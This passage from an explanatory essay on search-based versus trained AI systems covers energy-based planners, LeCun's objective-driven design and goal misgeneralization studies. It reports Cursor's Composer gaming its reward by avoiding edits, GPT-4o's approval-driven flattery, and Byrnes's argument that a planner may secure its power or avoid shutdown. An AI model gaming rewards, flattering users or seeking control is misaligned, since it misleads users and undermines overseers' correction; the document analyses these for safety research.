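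Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch than simulated training does, because people who are trying to get work done will not put up with them. They also argue that raising the reward leads to a better model if the reward truly captures what users want. Cursor did find both problems, which partly supports the first claim. The second claim depends on whether users' immediate reactions are a good measure of what they want.

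### GPT-4o's flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI did not measure how much each change contributed.

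The episode followed the same loop as Cursor's training, but in slow batches and with people deciding on each release. Users' approval helped train the model and then helped decide the launch, because a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and gave more weight to the users' reactions. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

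This is good evidence that training on approval can move a model towards flattery. It does not show that the model changed what its users liked, or that it planned to win their approval. The feedback loop also had little time to reinforce itself, since OpenAI began the release on April 24 and started to withdraw it on April 28. A product updated on Composer's fastest schedule could have had 19 new versions in that time.

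## What about systems designed to optimize at every inference?

Some designers define a system's answer as the solution to an optimization problem, and a program works on that problem every time someone uses the system. AlphaZero's tree search does this for board games. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, wants to build general AI on the same principle and argues that such AI would be controllable.

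### Scoring answers instead of producing them

An *energy-based* model takes an input x and a candidate answer y and outputs one number, the *energy* E(x, y), which is low when the answer fits the input. An ordinary network computes y directly from x, but here a program keeps the weights fixed and searches for the y with the lowest energy. This is direct optimization in Millidge's sense, except that the function it minimizes came from training.

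Suppose that training has produced an energy function for square roots, E(x, y) = (y² − x)². For the input 4, some candidate answers score as follows:

| Candidate y | −2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 25 |

A search will find 2 or −2, depending on where it starts. If a network that outputs a single number were trained on examples containing both roots equally often, squared error would push it towards their average, 0, which is not a root of 4. The energy function can represent two right answers with a wrong one between them. But each answer takes many evaluations instead of one pass, and the search may stop at a candidate that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

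*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) applies this method to transformers. The model assigns each prediction an energy, which is lower when the prediction fits its context better, and gradient descent then adjusts the prediction to lower that energy. Test-time training also uses gradient descent during use, but it changes the weights. According to the paper, energy-based models had been hard to scale up, and no publicly known foundation model was energy-based. The researchers therefore added training techniques that make the energy function smoother and closer to having a single valley, so the descent should get stuck in fewer places.

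### Layers defined by a solution

The same idea can apply to one layer of an otherwise ordinary network. An *optimization layer* uses the numbers it receives to set up an optimization problem and outputs the solution. For example, it might output the number closest to its input that does not exceed 2, so that 1 stays 1 and 3 becomes 2. An *equilibrium network* outputs a value that its layer would leave unchanged. If the layer turns z into 0.5z + x and the input x is 1, applying the layer repeatedly from 0 gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and values ever closer to 2, which the layer leaves unchanged.

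A system can output the solution to an optimization problem without searching for it. For example, the common function that replaces every negative number with zero finds the nearest number to its input that isn't negative, and it needs only one comparison. When no formula is available, a solver has to improve its estimate step by step, much as Flint's square-root program does. An equilibrium network may also settle on a value without minimizing anything, because it only has to solve an equation.

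### LeCun's proposal

In a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun described an agent that would choose its actions by minimizing a cost. In his slides on "objective-driven AI", LeCun (2023) presents both reasoning and planning as energy minimization. The agent has these main parts:

- **Perception** estimates the current state of the world.
- **The world model** predicts the states that a sequence of actions would lead to.
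- **The intrinsic cost** scores how bad a state is. Designers write it, and it never changes.
- **The critic** learns to estimate the intrinsic cost that will follow later.
- **The actor** searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost.

Another part, the configurator, adjusts the others to the task. The critic matters because the world model can predict only a limited way ahead. Suppose plan A leads to two states with a cost of 1 each, and the critic estimates a cost of 8 for everything afterwards. Plan B leads to two states with a cost of 3 each, and the critic estimates a cost of 1 afterwards. The actor chooses B because its total cost is 7, compared with 10 for A, even though A has the lower cost over the states the world model predicts.

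LeCun also proposed a kind of world model, the *joint embedding predictive architecture* or JEPA. It compresses camera input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts the future representation instead of the future picture. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) explains that a model predicting every pixel uses capacity on unpredictable surface detail.

### Planning a robot's movements

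*V-JEPA 2* (2025), from a team that included LeCun, describes a working version of part of this design. The researchers first trained a network to represent video by predicting missing parts of it. They then froze that network and trained a predictor with about 300 million weights on less than 62 hours of robot-arm video. This data included the arm's movements but no information about tasks or success.

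A person gives the system a picture of the desired result. The energy of an action is the difference between the representation that the model predicts after the action and the representation of the goal picture. To choose a movement, a program does the following:

1. It draws 800 candidate actions from a bell curve. Each action sets a change in the hand's position, angle and grip.
2. The model predicts the result of each candidate, and the program calculates its energy.
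3. The program recentres and resizes the bell curve to fit the best candidates.
4. After ten rounds, the robot carries out the action at the centre of the curve, takes a new picture and starts again.

The choice of one movement therefore involves 8,000 predictions. The researchers compared the system with Octo, which outputs actions directly, and with a planner that ran the same kind of search on Cosmos, a model that generates video. The table gives results from one of the two laboratories they used, with ten trials per task:

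| | Octo | Cosmos | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches before acting | No | Yes | Yes |
| Planning time per action | – | 4 minutes | 16 seconds |
| Reach a position | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 10% | 0% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 0% | 50% |

Search alone was not enough, since the Cosmos planner also searched but failed at almost everything except reaching. It considered only a tenth as many candidates per round because its predictions were so slow. The comparison with Octo does not isolate the effect of search either, because the two systems had different networks and training data.

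People also did some of the planning. The system searched only one action ahead. In the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers gave it pictures of two intermediate stages, and it pursued each for a fixed number of steps. They also tried several camera positions by hand until one worked.

### Larger and faster planners

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, removed the intermediate pictures. Their largest predictor has 8 billion weights, and they trained it on data from 12 kinds of robot. Planning takes several seconds on multiple processors. They also ran two models that take written instructions and output actions directly, π0-FAST and π0.5:

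| Model | Grasp | Lift an object | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | 67% | 50% | 27% |
| RoboJEPA, 4 billion weights | 60% | 30% | 21% |
| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues caution that the two kinds of model are not directly comparable, because a written instruction and a goal picture specify a task differently. They suspect the direct models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in those models' robot training data, whereas a planner that compares pictures does not depend on the word.

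One of their simulated tasks shows how much a designed search still depends on training. The arm had to reach a position behind a kitchen appliance, so moving straight towards the goal would leave it stuck. When the models had trained on predictions only two steps ahead, larger ones were not reliably better, and a model with 300 million weights beat one with a billion. After a final stage of training on ten-step predictions, results improved steadily with computing power, though models below 300 million weights still tended to end up on the wrong side of the appliance.

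Better predictions can improve results even when the objective stays the same. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) reports that a new predictor raised the success rate on a set of robot-arm tasks from 35.2% to 58.3%, with the same representation and goal score. Representing scenes as separate objects raised it further, to 86.1%.

Other researchers have made the search itself cheaper. Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026), in *LeWAM*, trained a small model that can either output actions directly or plan. To plan, it draws candidate sequences from its own policy, then improves them by gradient descent on the predicted distance from the goal. They compared it with LeWorldModel, a planner that LeCun co-authored, which starts from broad random guesses:

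| | LeWorldModel | LeWAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on ten simulated tasks | 50.9% | 93.5% |
| Success on four tasks with distant goals | 10.9% | 46.2% |
| Plans per second | 1.62 | 52.5 |

LeWAM also learned its representation differently, so the better search explains only part of the gain in success. Like AlphaZero, it uses an amortized policy to set the starting point for direct optimization. *Fast-JEPA* (2026) cut planning time to about 13 milliseconds and averaged a 73.8% success rate on four tasks.

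Some robot systems use a world model only in training, as Dreamer does. *La-JEPA* (2026) trains a network to predict future video, which shapes its representations, but the part that produces actions never receives those predictions.

| Case | What is varied | What scores the variants | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-Based Transformer | The prediction | A learned energy | During each prediction |
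| V-JEPA 2, RoboJEPA, and LeWAM when planning | Actions | Predicted distance from the goal picture | Before acting |
| La-JEPA, and LeWAM when acting directly | Nothing | Nothing | – |

LeCun left Meta to found AMI Labs, and Fortune (2025) quotes him as wanting systems that "can plan complex action sequences". Tech Times reported in June 2026 that the company had raised $1.03 billion and had no product. In September it was still in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report.

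LeCun's recent research suggests where such systems may be heading. LeWorldModel has only about 15 million weights and, according to French Tech Journal's profile of AMI Labs, plans 48 times faster than alternatives built on large pretrained models. DoNews' *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026) describes H-JEPA, a planner with several levels. The top level chooses a rough future state, and each lower level turns that state into nearer goals until the lowest one produces movements. LeCun had suggested such a hierarchy in 2022. The added levels address a weakness of LeWorldModel, which has only one level and succeeded only 18% of the time in a maze task.

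### Do written objectives limit behaviour?

AMI Labs connects this kind of planning with safety. According to NeuronFeed, a company directory, AMI Labs holds that world models let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails". The argument is that an objective-driven agent takes only actions that minimize its cost function, so if people write that function, they can add guardrails, which are terms that assign a high cost to dangerous actions.

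The design has an advantage over a mesa-optimizer, whose objective researchers would have to find among its weights. Anyone can redirect V-JEPA 2 without further training by giving it a different goal picture for its next search. But a written guardrail may limit behaviour less than it appears to.

Suppose that an agent chooses a number y and its task cost is (y − 3)², so it would ideally choose 3. Its designers want it to stay at or below 2, and they add a penalty of 4(y − 2)² for going over. Above 2, the slope of the total cost is

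2(y − 3) + 8(y − 2) = 10y − 22

which is zero at y = 2.2. The agent breaks the limit because the total cost there is 0.8, compared with 1 at the limit itself. Raising the penalty's weight from 4 to 100 moves the best choice to about 2.01, which is still over. For a target T above 2 and a penalty weight w, the best choice is 2 + (T − 2)/(1 + w), so the violation grows with the distance between the target and the limit:

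| Guardrail | Best choice, target 3 | Best choice, target 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty with weight 4 | 2.20 | 7.60 |
| Penalty with weight 100 | 2.01 | 2.28 |
| Candidates above 2 ruled out | 2 | 2 |

The problem is that this penalty is almost flat just above the limit. A penalty of c(y − 2) would keep the agent at exactly 2 as long as c is at least 2, but a target of 30 would require c to be at least 56. Ruling out every candidate above 2 works for any target.

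Designers can write a guardrail that an ideal search will satisfy, but a planning agent applies it to predicted outcomes. If the real force of a robot's grip is 10% higher than its world model predicts, a strict limit of 2 units allows a real force of 2.2 units.

### Searching among errors

Search can make such errors more damaging than they would be if they occurred at random. Suppose that 1,000 plans would each really cost 10, and that a learned model's estimates are off by random amounts with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest estimate will be about 6.8 on average, compared with about 8.5 if there were only ten plans. Considering more plans lowers the chosen plan's estimated cost but not its real cost. If the errors are larger for unfamiliar plans, the search will also tend to choose unfamiliar ones.

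The designers of these planners limit the search partly for this reason. In V-JEPA 2, no single action can move the hand more than about 13 centimetres, because larger actions were rare in the training data and the model's predictions for them are less reliable. LeWAM adds a small penalty for moving far from the plans that its policy proposed. Both systems also observe the real result before planning again, so a wrong prediction can't affect their actions for long. Another possible remedy is to correct the model during use. NYU CDS's *Ying Wang introduces world model that keeps learning after training* (2026) describes a model, co-developed by LeCun, that responds to mismatches between its predictions and the world while it plans.

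These are good answers for a robot arm, whose designers can say which movements are familiar and can tolerate a dropped cup. They are weaker where the first mistake is serious, because observing the result comes too late to prevent it. They also give up some of the benefit of search, which can find solutions nobody demonstrated.

### When the cost is itself learned

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues in *LeCun's “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that the proposal doesn't explain how to write the intrinsic cost, on which its safety depends. LeCun requires this cost to be immutable, to prevent a drift towards bad behaviour. He suggests including discomforts such as pain and hunger, a drive for curiosity, and social drives such as finding people's joy pleasant and their pain unpleasant.

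A programmer can calculate hunger from a battery's charge, but no one knows how to write a formula for human joy. Byrnes therefore guesses that LeCun might have people label video frames by how happy the humans in them look, train a network to predict the labels, and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost. The cost would then be immutable but still learned, with errors that a search could find. In Byrnes's example, an AI edits films of happy people and discovers that the frozen network gives certain textures an extremely high score.

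V-JEPA 2 has a mild form of this problem because its objective, though only one line of mathematics, compares representations produced by a trained network. In one test, the correct action was to move the hand by 0.1 in one direction, but the energy was lowest at about 0.05. Replanning makes this error harmless in a reaching task, because the hand still gets there in more steps.

The critic adds another learned score. It estimates future costs from past experience, so it is least reliable for plans unlike anything the agent has done. Byrnes points out that an AI able to invent new technology would have many such plans to choose from, and any that the critic wrongly rated as very good would stand out.

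Byrnes's other criticism would apply even if every score were accurate. An agent that minimizes hunger has a reason to secure its own power supply in case people decide not to recharge it. He argues that removing hunger from the list would not be enough, because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more control over one's situation. LeCun has argued elsewhere that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. Byrnes's argument is compatible with this, because it requires only a planner that correctly predicts that losing power would raise its costs.

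A defender could fairly answer that designers can add costs for seizing resources or resisting shutdown, and that no other practical method comes with a proof of safety either. But adding such costs requires a definition of "seizing resources" with no loopholes that a capable search could find, and designers would probably have to learn that definition from examples too. Byrnes accepts that a suitable cost may exist, since many people are kind without anyone forcing them to be, but he objects that nobody yet knows how to write one.

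## What does the distinction predict about behaviour in new situations?

People often use the distinction to predict how a system will behave in conditions absent from its training. *Optimisation* predicts that selected systems will generalize poorly, and that systems guided by predictions will keep achieving their goal as far as their model of the world allows. On this view, a set of trained responses should fail clumsily, while a system that searches should stay competent but may pursue the wrong goal. Extra computing at run time should help the system that searches but not the trained responses.

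### Competent agents with the wrong target

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts on the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on randomly generated levels that always had the coin at the right-hand end. The agents were feedforward networks trained with model-free methods. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

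This is *goal misgeneralization*: a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its training rewarded. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that the agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it had mostly been hitting the coin by accident. The first two examples below come from Langosco's group and the other three from Shah's:

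| System | Conditions in training or in the prompt | New conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent rewarded for opening chests with keys | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collected all the keys before opening the last chests |
| Agent rewarded for reaching a yellow line | One yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Chose the gem 89% of the time |
| Agent rewarded for visiting spheres in order | A partner that knew the order | A partner that always got it wrong | Followed the partner and scored far below random play |
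| Agent that collects apples and avoids monsters | Games of 25 steps, with monsters almost always present | Games of 200 steps | Kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone |
| The language model Gopher | Ten sums with two unknowns each | A sum with no unknowns | Asked "What's 6?" before answering |

The sphere agent received its past reward as an input, so it had the information to notice that following the partner was a mistake. It also failed clumsily when the researchers flipped its view upside down, getting stuck near the top of the map.

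Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough to teach general skills, and a simpler target that correlates with the reward throughout training. CoinRun levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position, so the agents learned to cross unfamiliar levels without learning to look for the coin. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In Shah's version, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that learned to pursue the coin by continuing to train in the new levels without reward information.

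None of this required a search. Shah and colleagues note that goal misgeneralization can occur without search, and Langosco and colleagues write that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Some model-free networks do look ahead, so these agents might have too, but nobody had shown that they did.

One of Langosco's tests counts against the idea that the agent searched by ranking its moves by estimated future reward. A second output of the network produced these estimates, which during training were highest just before the wall at the end of the level. The researchers then made the wall passable. An agent that ranked its moves by these estimates would have stopped just before the wall, but this agent went through and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall.

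The test also partly answers Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that the same behaviour fits many descriptions of a goal. "Reach the wall" and "move right" fit the behaviour in the training levels equally well, and testing in a new situation ruled one of them out, though many other descriptions remain possible.

### A maze network with a movable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the internals of another of Langosco's agents. It had learned to reach a piece of cheese that was always in or near the top right corner of a maze. The researchers moved the cheese and studied about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverged.

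The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes. A statistical model that used only three distances predicted its choices with 82.4% accuracy, so they were not random. The network was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the path was the same length. Straight-line distance would not affect a planner that counted steps, so the network may have been responding partly to how near the cheese looked.

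About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the cheese's location. When the researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes. Using activity from mazes with the cheese in the same place changed the move in 11%. Raising one of the layer's 32,768 activations often sent the network to the corresponding part of the maze. Raising an activation worked less well than moving the cheese itself, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

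Being able to redirect a network does not prove that it searches, since a thermostat's target can also be changed and a thermostat does not search. The researchers could partly redirect this network, but they did not find it comparing routes.

### When a search has the wrong objective

Shah and colleagues also give a simple example of a system that does search. An assistant learns a traveller's preferences from past bookings, then scores every available flight and books the best. The traveller, Alice, dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant instead learns weights of 1, −5 and 2, which explain her past choices equally well. The first three flights below come from one of those choices, and the last two are an invented new choice:

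| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Alice's score | Assistant's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, chosen | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| Past, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| Past, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| New | 3 | 0 | No | −3 | 3 |
| New | 9 | 0 | Yes | −12 | 11 |

The assistant books the expensive night flight. A longer list of flights would let it find one that Alice likes even less. People expect a search with the wrong goal to pursue it competently like this. But the CoinRun agents behaved in much the same way, so we can't identify the mechanism from the behaviour alone.

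Systems that search can also fail clumsily, as MuZero's search did in the lunar landing task when its policy did not guide it. A search works well only where its model and scores remain accurate.

### Does extra computing help only systems that search?

Extra computing time makes a chess program with tree search stronger, but it also helped the Sokoban network, which was trained with a model-free method. The training method is therefore a poor guide to whether extra computing time will help.

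Language models that write out their reasoning are harder to classify. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether their mistakes look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They asked models the same questions many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has an average squared error of 16, all of it from bias. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same error, all of it from variance. The share of error that comes from variance is called *error-incoherence*.

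The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and safety questions. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain the pattern, but it also held between shorter and longer attempts at the same question, which were about equally accurate. When models were given a larger reasoning budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence usually fell slightly.

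Extra computation helps these models, but their remaining errors on long tasks are mostly inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They argue that language models are not optimizers by default and that making them act as optimizers takes considerable effort.

The results support this only for certain kinds of task. The researchers believe that training had rewarded roughly the right thing on these tasks, so the tests did not recreate the CoinRun situation, where pursuing the wrong target had always been rewarded in training. Inconsistent answers also don't rule out a search, since a search with random steps could fail differently each time. Error-incoherence is a proportion, so it can rise even when bias and variance both fall, if bias falls faster.

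### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

A system may miss a goal because it lacks the ability or because it does not use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these with a score:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with random errors. Suppose random choices give 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. It has gained 1.5 cm of a possible 2 cm over random choice, so its score is 75%. A model that measures badly can still score 100% if its towers are as tall as its measuring skill allows.

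Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in spring 2025 and found that most fell short of full goal-directedness. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and an encouraging prompt helped only a little.

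The score covers only the goal in the prompt, but a model that stops measuring early may be following a trained preference for short answers. The score also depends only on results, so a table of good moves could get 100% without any search.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined such tests with probes in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to cross grids with walls to reach a goal square. Rotating or mirroring a grid did not significantly change its performance. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time, but it also picked up a useless key in 17% of runs without a door. Arghal and colleagues suspect it had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games.

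Probes recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the agent's mistaken moves would have been correct if this map had been accurate. This suggests that many errors came from a wrong picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue a goal, though some moves would fit a rough map by chance. Probes predicted the agent's next move with 66.5% accuracy after it had reasoned, but they predicted its next five moves correctly at most 7.3% of the time. Changing the activations in a single layer did not reliably change the agent's behaviour, so the experiments could not establish that it acts on these maps and plans.

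### Are amortized systems safer?

In his post for Conjecture, Millidge argued that amortized systems are probably much safer than direct optimizers. With enough computing power, a direct optimizer can find actions unlike anything it has done before, so its safety depends on its objective. An amortized system reproduces patterns in its training data, and more computing power mainly makes it do so more accurately. If the data contain little dangerous behaviour, greater accuracy should make the system safer. He also argued that a language model cannot supply a textbook from 2100 that solves AI alignment, because its training data contain only present-day guesses about what one might look like.

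CoinRun shows a weakness in this argument. The agent failed because it kept running right, as it had in the past. Familiar behaviour can have bad results when the situation changes, although the agent is at least unlikely to invent a new strategy.

Broad training data weaken the claim further. Text from the internet describes fraud, persuasion and hacking, so staying close to the data rules out much less for a language model than for a maze agent. One reader of the post pointed out that reinforcement learning agents use extra compute to gather more experience, which can include the same unwanted solutions a planner would find. Removing these solutions from the data might be as hard as preventing a planner from finding them.

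Millidge expects advanced AI to combine an amortized part with search. The safety of the amortized part is then weak evidence that the whole system is safe, because the search can select that part's rarest outputs, as TTT-Discover did with a language model's attempts at mathematical problems.

He also acknowledged that an amortized system might contain a hidden search and so look safer than it is. He thought a powerful search would be difficult within one pass but possible across many. The searches found so far inside single networks are modest, so this objection is stronger for models that write out long reasoning.

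His argument works best for a system that has narrow training data, fixed weights and no outer search, and that runs in conditions like those in training. Few language-model agents fit that description.

### Tools and agents

People often sort AI systems into *tools*, which do a task and leave decisions to their users, and *agents*, which pursue goals by acting on their own. A system can search without being an agent. A chess engine, for example, searches intensively but considers only legal chess moves. However far ahead it looks, its options never include buying more computers or stopping someone from switching it off.

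A solver for a formal problem is equally contained if its answer goes only to a person who checks it. Connecting the same solver to a power grid would change the risk without changing the search. If its designers had left out a safety limit, it might overload a line because doing so had the lowest calculated cost.

Conversely, a policy that compares nothing can act for a long time and do harm, as the sphere agent did to its own score. Knowing whether a system searches is therefore not enough. One also needs to know what it searches over, how much of the world it models and what its outputs can affect:

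| System | Search at run time | Options compared | What it models | What its outputs affect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Legal moves | The board | The game |
| CoinRun agent | Not shown | – | Unknown | A character in a game |
| Flight assistant | Yes, over a short list | Available flights | Three features of each flight | Someone's travel and money |
| Language-model agent for programming | Sometimes, in its text or the surrounding code | Programs, commands and plans | Much of what people write about | Any files and services it can reach |

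Search matters most in the last row, where a better search could find harmful plans that a narrower system could not represent. But a language model that only answers maths questions could have the same weights as one that runs a company's servers, and only the second has the access that would let a mistake delete a database.
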